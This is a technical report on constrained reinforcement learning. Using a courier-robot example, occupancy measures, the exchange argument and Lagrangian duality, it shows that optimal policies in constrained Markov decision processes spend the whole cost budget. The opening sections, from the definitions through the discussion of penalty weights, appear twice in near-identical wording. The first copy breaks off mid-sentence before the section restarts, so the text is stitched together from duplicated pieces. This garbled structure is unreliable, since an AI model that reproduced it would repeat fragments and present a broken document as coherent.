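# Why optimal constrained policies spend the entire cost budget

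## What is a cost budget, and what is a constrained agent asked to do with it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, that measures something the designer wants to keep low, such as collisions or energy use. The cost budget is the limit on how much cost the agent may accumulate on average. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). When the budget prevents the agent from collecting more reward, the best permitted behaviour uses the whole budget, which leaves no margin if the designer has underestimated the cost.

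### The parts of the problem

At each time step $t$, the agent is in some state $s_t$, for instance the positions of a robot and the people around it, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and returns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy $\pi$, which gives each available action a probability in every state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

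The cost is often simple. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered space. By default, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise.

To compare policies one needs totals. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward and the expected cost of a policy as

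$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is one episode produced by following $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such episodes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost incurred a hundred steps from now counts about 37% as much as one incurred now. Discounting is optional. Ray and colleagues add up the undiscounted rewards and costs of a finite-length episode, and the problem has the same form.

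With $d$ for the cost limit, the constrained agent's task is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and its slack is the unspent part of its budget, $d-J_c$. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for most of what follows.

The example used throughout this report is a courier robot that makes one delivery per episode and chooses between two routes at the depot. The fast route runs through a crowded market. It earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 40, where a unit of cost is one second spent too close to a pedestrian. The slow route goes around the market, earns 4 and has an expected cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 25, so always taking the fast route exceeds it by 15, and always taking the slow route leaves 15 unused.

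The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. The fast route might cost nothing on a quiet morning and 90 on a holiday, but only its mean of 40 enters the problem. The average also covers the choice of route. A robot that takes the fast route one day in five has an expected cost of $0.2\times 40+0.8\times 10=16$, which is well within the budget, even though its expected cost on each fast day is 40. A feasible policy therefore meets the limit in the long run, but any single delivery may exceed it. Ray and colleagues list several stricter constraints: a bound on the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level, a bound on the mean cost in the worst fraction of outcomes (the conditional value at risk), or a separate limit in every state. They used the plain average in their own experiments.

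The second feature is that the objective doesn't reward lowering cost below the limit, because cost appears only in the constraint. Two policies with the same reward and expected costs of 24 and 3 are equally good solutions, and a policy with slightly more reward and a cost of 25 is better than both. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a "saturation point" past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit marks that point.

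The defence is reasonable when the limit does mark such a point, which depends on how the designer chose it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier robot-control experiments whose designers trained an agent without a constraint and then picked limits from the range of costs it typically incurred. A limit chosen this way is convenient for testing, but there is little reason to think that a cost just under it is as safe as one far below. Unlike the objective, Ray and colleagues' own scoring rules distinguish between two agents that satisfy the constraint and earn the same reward, and the one with the lower average cost over the whole of training ranks higher.

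### Where a policy spends its time

The totals $J_r$ and $J_c$ are awkward to handle as functions of the policy. If the robot changes how often it turns left at the first junction, it also changes how often it arrives at every later junction, and the probabilities multiply along the way. The usual remedy is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the (discounted) share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

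$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The sum adds the probabilities of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at each step from 0 onward, with later steps discounted. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the sums so that they total one over all state-action pairs.

Expected cost then takes a simple form. The average cost at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its cost. Adding these up over time with their discounts, and swapping the order of the two sums, gives

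$$J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),\qquad J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The cost $c(s,a)$ and reward $r(s,a)$ do not depend on the agent's policy. Total cost and total reward are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, since each is a weighted sum of it with constant weights.

The formula also makes a cost limit easier to interpret. If the cost is 1 when the agent behaves unsafely and 0 otherwise, the sum on the left is the share of time the agent spends behaving unsafely. Roy and colleagues use this to let designers state limits as frequencies. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so a limit of 25 on the discounted total allows unsafe behaviour for a quarter of the discounted time.

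Only some tables of shares can come from a policy, since the agent cannot leave a state more often than it enters it. These conditions are linear equations, and the tables that satisfy them form a convex set, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. Each occupancy measure comes from a policy, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the formula for recovering it. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\rho(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\rho(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$, and in states that the policy never reaches, any choice will do. The problem is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear conditions. For costs measured as long-run averages, Altman and Shwartz (1991) showed in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that the corners of the convex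 set are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

The courier robot has one decision per episode, so its occupancy measure is tiny. For tasks with a finite length one can drop the discounting and count expected visits per episode, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) does. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, the two entries are $p$ for "depot, fast" and $1-p$ for "depot, slow", and

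$$J_r=10p+4(1-p)=4+6p,\qquad J_c=40p+10(1-p)=10+30p.$$

We can plot each policy on a chart with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. The slow route is at cost 10 and reward 4, and the fast route is at cost 40 and reward 10. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the robot's policy moves along the straight line between them, gaining 0.2 of reward for each extra unit of cost. A robot that goes fast one day in five has cost 16 and reward 5.2, and one that goes fast four days in five has cost 34 and reward 8.8. The limit is a vertical line at cost 25, which crosses the segment between these two policies. Feasible policies lie on this line or to its left.

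Only the policies at the ends of the segment are deterministic. In an ordinary Markov decision process, with a reward and no limits, it is enough to search among deterministic policies. Roy and colleagues point out that this fails in general for CMDPs, where the best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit, that policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

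### Why a limit and not a penalty

Constrained Markov decision processes come from operations research and predate their use in AI safety. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher says it is about a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high, and the book covers the control of a queue in detail. Altman and Shwartz credit linear-programming solutions for the finite case to earlier work by Derman and by Hordijk and Kallenberg. Ray and colleagues later proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns.

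The designer could instead fold the cost into the reward, by picking a weight $w$ and training an ordinary agent to maximise $J_r-wJ_c$, but for the courier robot no weight singles out a policy with a cost between 10 and 40. The fast route scores $10-40w$ and the slow route $4-10w$. For any weight below 0.2 the robot always goes fast, at a cost of 40, and for any weight above 0.2 it always goes slow, at a cost of 10. At exactly 0.2 every mixture of the two routes scores 2, so the objective gives no reason to choose one over another. The limit of 25 does not appear in this objective, so changing it to 20 or 30 does not affect the calculation.

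Ray and colleagues say that, in general, a designer cannot translate a desired safety level into the correct penalty weight, or check that weight, before training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing. They add that even a weight that produces safe behaviour by the end of training does not ensure safe behaviour during training.

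Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find penalty weights that work as requirements are added. Their agent, built with video-game characters in mind, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding an empty battery 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker alone, all seven agents met the requirement and many also performed the task well. With marker and lava together, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. A finer grid or a better search method would presumably have found something, and they acknowledge that expert knowledge can make the search easier, but successful combinations became much rarer with each added requirement.

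The meaning of a weight can even depend on details of the training code. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested lava penalties from 0 to 1.

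## What is a cost budget, and what is a constrained agent asked to do with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures something the designer wants to keep low, such as collisions or energy use, and a cost budget, which limits how much cost the agent may accumulate on average. The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Whenever the budget prevents the agent from earning more reward, the best permitted behaviour spends all of it, which leaves no margin if the designer has underestimated the cost.

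### The parts of the problem

At each time step $t$, the agent is in some state $s_t$, such as the positions of a robot and the people around it, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and returns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each available action in every state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

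The cost is often simple. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered space. By default, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise.

To compare policies one needs totals. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward and the expected cost of a policy as

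$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is one episode generated by following $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such episodes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost a hundred steps from now has about 37% of the weight of a cost now. Discounting is optional, and the problem has the same form without it. Ray and colleagues, for example, sum the undiscounted rewards and costs of a finite-length episode.

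With $d$ for the cost limit, the constrained agent's task is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that meets the inequality is feasible, and the unspent part of its budget, $d-J_c$, is its slack. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for most of this report.

For example, a courier robot makes one delivery per episode and can take either of two routes. Each second it spends too close to a pedestrian adds one unit of cost. The fast route runs through a crowded market and has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 40. The slow route goes around the market and has a reward of 4 and an expected cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 25, so always taking the fast route exceeds it by 15, while always taking the slow route leaves 15 unused.

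The limit applies to expected cost, which is averaged over episodes and over the agent's choice of route. The fast route might incur a cost of 0 on a quiet morning and 90 on a holiday, but only its mean of 40 enters the problem. A robot that takes the fast route one day in five has an expected cost of $0.2\times 40+0.8\times 10=16$, which is well within the limit, even though its expected cost on each fast day is 40. A feasible policy therefore meets the limit in the long run, but no single delivery is guaranteed to stay within it. Ray and colleagues list several stricter versions: a bound on the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level, a bound on the mean cost in the worst fraction of outcomes (the conditional value at risk), or a separate limit in every state. They used the plain average in their own experiments.

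The other feature is that cost appears only in the inequality, so lowering it further below the limit does not improve the objective. Two policies with the same reward and expected costs of 24 and 3 are equally good solutions, and a policy with slightly more reward and an expected cost of 25 is better than both. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a "saturation point" past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit marks that point.

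The defence is reasonable where the limit does mark such a point, which depends on how the designer chose it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier set of simulated control experiments whose designers first trained an agent without constraints, looked at the costs it typically ran up, and picked their limits from that range. A limit chosen this way is convenient for testing, but there is little reason to think that a cost just under it is as safe as one far below. Ray and colleagues' scoring rules for Safety Gym do give some credit for low cost. When two agents satisfy the constraint and earn the same reward, the one with the lower average cost over the whole of training ranks higher.

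### Where a policy spends its time

The totals $J_r$ and $J_c$ are awkward to handle as functions of the policy, because, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes, they are non-linear in it. If a robot changes how often it turns left at the first junction, it also changes how often it arrives at every later junction, and the probabilities multiply along the way. The usual remedy is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the (discounted) share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

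$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The sum adds the chances of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step 0, step 1 and so on, with later steps discounted. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the sum so that the shares over all state-action pairs add up to one.

Expected cost then takes a simple form. The average cost at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its cost. Adding these up over time with their discounts, and swapping the order of the two sums, gives

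$$J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),\qquad J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The task fixes $c(s,a)$ and $r(s,a)$, whatever the agent does. Total cost and total reward are therefore weighted sums of the occupancy measure with constant weights, so both are linear in it.

The formula also shows how much unsafe behaviour a limit allows. If the cost is 1 when the agent behaves unsafely and 0 otherwise, the sum in $J_c$ is the share of discounted time it spends behaving unsafely. Roy and colleagues use this to let designers state limits as frequencies. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so a limit of 25 on the discounted total allows unsafe behaviour for a quarter of the discounted time.

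Only some tables of shares can come from a policy, since the agent cannot leave a state more often than it enters it or starts there. These conditions are linear equations, and the tables that satisfy them form a convex set, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure and belongs to some policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the formula for recovering that policy. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\rho(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\rho(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$, and in states that the policy never reaches, any choice will do. The problem is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear conditions. For long-run average costs, Altman and Shwartz (1991) showed in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that the corners of the convex set correspond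 to the deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state.

The courier robot has one decision per episode, so its occupancy measure is tiny. For tasks of finite length one can drop the discounting and count expected visits per episode, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) does. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, the two entries are $p$ for "depot, fast" and $1-p$ for "depot, slow", and

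$$J_r=10p+4(1-p)=4+6p,\qquad J_c=40p+10(1-p)=10+30p.$$

On a chart with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, the slow route is a point at cost 10 and reward 4, and the fast route is a point at cost 40 and reward 10. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the robot's policy moves along the straight line from the slow point to the fast point, gaining 0.2 of reward for each extra unit of cost. Going fast one day in five gives cost 16 and reward 5.2, and going fast four days in five gives cost 34 and reward 8.8. The cost limit is a vertical line at 25, which crosses the segment between these two policies. The feasible policies are on or to the left of that line.

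Only the policies at the ends of the segment are deterministic. In an ordinary Markov decision process, without constraints, it is enough to search among deterministic policies. Roy and colleagues point out that this is not true in general for CMDPs, where the best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, that policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions whose probabilities need not be equal.

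### Why a limit and not a penalty

The formalism comes from the theory of controlled random processes and predates its use in AI safety. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). According to its publisher, the book is about a single controller with several objectives, such as reducing delays while increasing throughput. One chapter covers the control of a queue. Altman and Shwartz credit linear-programming solutions for the finite case to earlier work by Derman and by Hordijk and Kallenberg. Ray and colleagues later proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns.

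An alternative is to fold the cost into the reward. The designer picks a weight $w$ and trains an ordinary agent to maximise $J_r-wJ_c$. For the courier robot, the fast route then scores $10-40w$ and the slow route $4-10w$. For any weight below 0.2 the robot always goes fast, at a cost of 40, and for any weight above 0.2 it always goes slow, at a cost of 10. At exactly 0.2 every mixture of the two scores 2, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. No weight singles out a policy with a cost between 10 and 40. The limit does not appear in the calculation, so moving it from 25 to 20 or 30 has no effect.

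Ray and colleagues state that, in general, a designer cannot determine and check which penalty weight will produce a desired level of safety before running the training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, while too large a penalty may produce one that learns nothing. They add that even a weight that yields safe behaviour at the end of training does not ensure safe behaviour during training.

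Roy and colleagues measured how hard it can be to find penalty weights that work. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding an empty battery 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker alone, all seven agents met the requirement and many also did the task well. With marker and lava together, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. Success became much rarer as requirements were added, though a finer grid or a better search method might have found weights that worked, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge can make the search easier.

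The effect of a given penalty weight can depend on details of the training code. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports tests of lava penalty weights from 0 to 1. When the penalty was added directly to the reward, even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. When the penalties were added one step later, to the estimates of how much better an action is than average, and a battery penalty was also present, the agent visited lava more often at weights up to 0.5.

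Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using limits throughout deep learning. In one of their examples, a network must have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight by bisection took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight also loosens it but can pass for routine tuning.

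Their objection applies to fixed weights on the cost itself. It does not apply to classical penalty methods, which keep $d$ in the formula by penalizing only the excess over the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty such as the square of the excess typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients make training noisy and can make the agent overly cautious.

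Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint when a quantity is a soft preference or one goal among several. They also grant that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data.

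## Why does the best permitted policy use up the whole budget?

A courier robot that always takes the slow route earns 4 and leaves 15 of its 25 units of budget unspent. If it takes the fast route one day in ten, its expected reward rises from 4 to 4.6 and its expected cost from 10 to 13, still within the budget. Any policy that leaves budget unspent can be improved this way, by occasionally following a policy that earns more, even if that policy would exceed the budget on its own. The best permitted policy therefore spends the whole budget, unless no other policy earns more.

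### The exchange argument

Fan and colleagues state the result for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, and for all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They assume that at least one policy is feasible and that every policy that would maximise reward without the limit costs more than $d$. Then every optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the constrained problem satisfies $J_c(\pi^*)=d$.

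The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends less than the budget, so $J_c(\pi^*)<d$. Let $\pi_r$ be a policy that maximises reward when there is no limit on cost. Both policies exist because the occupancy measures form a closed and bounded set and reward is linear in them. By assumption, $J_c(\pi_r)>d$.

The reward maximiser $\pi_r$ earns strictly more than $\pi^*$. No policy earns more than $\pi_r$, and if the two earned the same, $\pi^*$ would be a feasible reward maximiser, which contradicts the assumption that none exists.

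Now mix the two. For a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, take the weighted average of their occupancy measures, $\rho_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\rho_{\pi^*}+\alpha\rho_{\pi_r}$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so $\rho_\alpha$ belongs to some policy $\pi_\alpha$. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so

$$J_r(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)J_r(\pi^*)+\alpha J_r(\pi_r),\qquad J_c(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)J_c(\pi^*)+\alpha J_c(\pi_r).$$

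For any $\alpha$ above 0, the mixed policy earns more than $\pi^*$. Its cost climbs from $J_c(\pi^*)$ towards $J_c(\pi_r)$ as $\alpha$ grows, and stays within the limit as long as

$$\alpha\le\frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r)-J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The numerator is the slack of $\pi^*$ and the denominator is the extra cost of the reward maximiser. Both are positive, so some positive $\alpha$ satisfies the inequality. The corresponding $\pi_\alpha$ is feasible and earns more reward than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ was not optimal.

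For a courier robot that goes fast one day in five, the slack is 9 and always going fast would cost 24 more, so $\alpha$ can rise to $9/24=0.375$. The mixed policy goes fast with probability $0.625\times 0.2+0.375=0.5$ and costs exactly 25. If the robot starts with a policy of always taking the slow route, $\alpha$ can rise to $15/30=0.5$, which gives the same mixed policy.

Mixing occupancy measures differs from averaging action probabilities. Suppose one policy always turns left and another always turns right. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left or right with equal probability at each junction, so it goes left at two junctions in a row with probability 1/4. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures does so with probability 1/2. The policy recovered from this mixture picks a direction at random at the first junction and then keeps turning that way, because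 only the left-turning policy visits the junction on the left.

The distinction matters because the problem is convex in occupancy measures but not in the policy's parameters. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) construct a small CMDP in which reward is not a concave function of the parameters and the set of feasible parameters is not convex, so the midpoint between two feasible settings may be infeasible. The exchange argument avoids this difficulty by using occupancy measures throughout.

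The theorem assumes that no reward maximiser is feasible. This is equivalent to assuming that the constraint is binding, in the sense that removing it would raise the best attainable reward. If no reward maximiser is feasible, the best feasible policy earns strictly less than a reward maximiser does, whereas removing the limit gains nothing if one is already feasible. If the theorem instead assumed that the constraint is active at the optimum, it would be true by definition, because an active constraint is one that the policy meets with equality.

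The assumption must hold for every reward-maximising policy. If a third route also earned 10 but cost only 20, taking it would be optimal and would leave 5 units unspent, even though the route through the market still exceeds the limit. With several costs, the same mixing argument shows only that an optimal policy uses up at least one of its budgets.

### Putting a price on cost

The exchange argument shows where the optimum lies. Lagrange's method, which replaces the limit with a price on cost, also shows how much the limit costs in reward. The Lagrangian is

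$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much reward each unit of cost is worth. A policy loses $\lambda$ in reward for every unit of cost above the limit $d$ and gains $\lambda$ for every unit below it. The multiplier resembles the penalty weight $w$, except that the formula still includes $d$, and the problem rather than the designer determines the right value of $\lambda$.

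A policy $\pi^*$ and a multiplier $\lambda^*$ satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions when

$$\begin{aligned}
&L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda^*) &&\text{(stationarity)}\\
&J_c(\pi^*)\le d &&\text{(primal feasibility)}\\
&\lambda^*\ge 0 &&\text{(dual feasibility)}\\
&\lambda^*\,\bigl(J_c(\pi^*)-d\bigr)=0 &&\text{(complementary slackness)}
\end{aligned}$$

Stationarity means that no policy scores higher than $\pi^*$ when each unit of cost lowers the score by $\lambda^*$. Textbooks usually write this condition as a gradient equal to zero, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) does. The form with a maximum is safer for a CMDP. An occupancy measure cannot have negative entries, so the maximum often lies at an edge of the permitted set, where the gradient need not be zero. Primal feasibility requires the policy to stay within the budget.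 Dual feasibility rules out a negative multiplier, which would reward the agent for incurring cost. Complementary slackness requires the multiplier or the unspent budget, or both, to be zero.

Any pair that satisfies all four conditions solves the constrained problem. For every feasible policy $\pi$,

$$J_r(\pi)\;\le\;L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\le\;L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)\;=\;J_r(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality, $J_r(\pi) \le L(\pi,\lambda^*)$, holds because $\pi$ is within the cost limit and $\lambda^*$ is not negative, so the Lagrangian adds a nonnegative term to the reward. Stationarity gives the middle inequality, and complementary slackness gives the final equality. So no feasible policy has a higher reward than $\pi^*$.

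Showing that an optimal policy always has such a multiplier requires duality. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, let $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the highest score any policy can reach, feasible or not. This dual function is never below the best permitted reward, because every feasible policy scores at least its own reward. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound.

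For a finite CMDP the dual problem is itself a linear program, which *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* writes out for constraints that keep a total above a threshold. With the signs changed to suit a cost limit, it becomes

$$\min_{W,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\sum_s\beta(s)W(s)+\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')$$

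for every state $s$ and action $a$. Here $\beta(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. At the solution, $W(s)$ is the largest total of reward minus priced cost that the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, at least for the states where episodes start.

Linear programs have a property called strong duality. If a linear program has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal. A finite CMDP with a feasible policy has an optimal solution, so there is a price $\lambda^*\ge 0$ with $D(\lambda^*)=J_r(\pi^*)$. Then

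$$J_r(\pi^*)=D(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi^*)-\lambda^*\bigl(J_c(\pi^*)-d\bigr)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi^*).$$

The middle expression is the score of $\pi^*$ at multiplier $\lambda^*$, so it cannot exceed the maximum $D(\lambda^*)$. It is also at least $J_r(\pi^*)$, because $\pi^*$ is within the limit. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the expressions in it are equal. Therefore $\lambda^*(J_c(\pi^*)-d)=0$ (complementary slackness), and $\pi^*$ reaches the maximum $D(\lambda^*)$ (stationarity).

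By complementary slackness, the optimal policy spends the whole budget if $\lambda^*$ is above 0, but it can also do so when $\lambda^*$ is 0. For example, if the courier robot's limit is raised to exactly 40, the robot always goes fast and spends all 40 units. Removing the limit would change nothing, and $\lambda=0$ satisfies all four conditions, so the constraint is active but not binding.

At a limit of 40, every multiplier $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 satisfies the conditions, because the fast route scores at least as well as the slow one at each value. One positive multiplier is therefore enough to show that the policy spends its budget, but it does not show that the limit reduces the achievable reward. To show that, we must rule out $\lambda=0$. When the constraint is binding, no feasible policy maximises the unconstrained reward, but stationarity at $\lambda=0$ would make $\pi^*$ such a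 policy. Every valid multiplier is then positive, so complementary slackness gives $J_c(\pi^*)=d$, which proves the boundary theorem a second way.

### The courier robot, solved

With the limit back at 25, no reward maximiser is feasible, because always going fast costs 40. The optimal policy must therefore cost exactly 25. Its cost is $10+30p$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the fast route, so $p=1/2$ and the reward is $4+6\times\tfrac12=7$.

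Stationarity determines the multiplier $\lambda$. Each route's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The robot uses both routes, so their scores must be equal. If one were higher, always taking that route would score better than mixing the two. Setting $10-40\lambda=4-10\lambda$ gives $\lambda^*=6/30=0.2$, and each route then scores 2. The dual function, which is the better route's score plus the Lagrangian's constant term $25\lambda$, is also minimized at $\lambda=0.2$.

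| Price $\lambda$ | Fast route after the charge | Slow route after the charge | Dual function $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 1 | 8.5 |

The lowest value is 7, at a price of 0.2, and it equals the best permitted reward.

The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ does not by itself determine the optimal policy, because every mixture of the routes ties at 0.2. Only the half-and-half mixture also satisfies primal feasibility and complementary slackness. So the penalized problem need not have the same solutions as the constrained problem, although the two have the same optimal value at $\lambda^*$. This qualifies the claim in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) that the two problems are equivalent.

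Paternain and colleagues' main theorem extends strong duality beyond the finite case. They allow continuous states and actions in closed and bounded sets, with bounded rewards, and prove that the best permitted reward equals the lowest value of the dual function if some policy has slack. Their proof uses the same mixing of occupancy measures as the exchange argument.

### What a unit of budget is worth

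The function $v(d)$ gives the best reward attainable with a limit of $d$. For the courier robot, $v(24)=6.8$, $v(25)=7$ and $v(26)=7.2$. The multiplier, 0.2, is the reward gained with one more unit of budget or lost with one unit less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the economists' term for it, the shadow price of the constraint.

In general the multiplier gives a bound. For any other limit $d'$,

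$$v(d')\;\le\;v(d)+\lambda^*\,(d'-d).$$

Ding and colleagues prove this by bounding the reward of any policy $\pi$ with cost at most $d'$. The reward equals the policy's Lagrangian score plus $\lambda^*(J_c(\pi)-d)$. The score is at most $D(\lambda^*) = v(d)$, and the added term is at most $\lambda^*(d'-d)$, so the reward is at most $v(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d)$.

The bound is exact for small changes around 25, but it can be loose for large ones. At a limit of 50, the bound is 12, but the robot can earn only 10 because the fast route needs a limit of no more than 40. Raising the budget never makes the next unit more valuable, because $v$ is concave. Paternain and colleagues show that $v$ is concave by mixing the best policies for two different limits. The mixture's average cost is within the average of the limits, and it earns the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for the average limit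 earns at least that much.

The bound also strengthens the boundary theorem. Take a feasible policy that spends less than the limit, and let $d'$ be the cost it actually incurs. Its reward is at most $v(d')$, and therefore at most $v(d)$ minus $\lambda^*$ times its slack. Rearranged,

$$d-J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{v(d)-J_r(\pi)}{\lambda^*}\qquad\text{when }\lambda^*>0.$$

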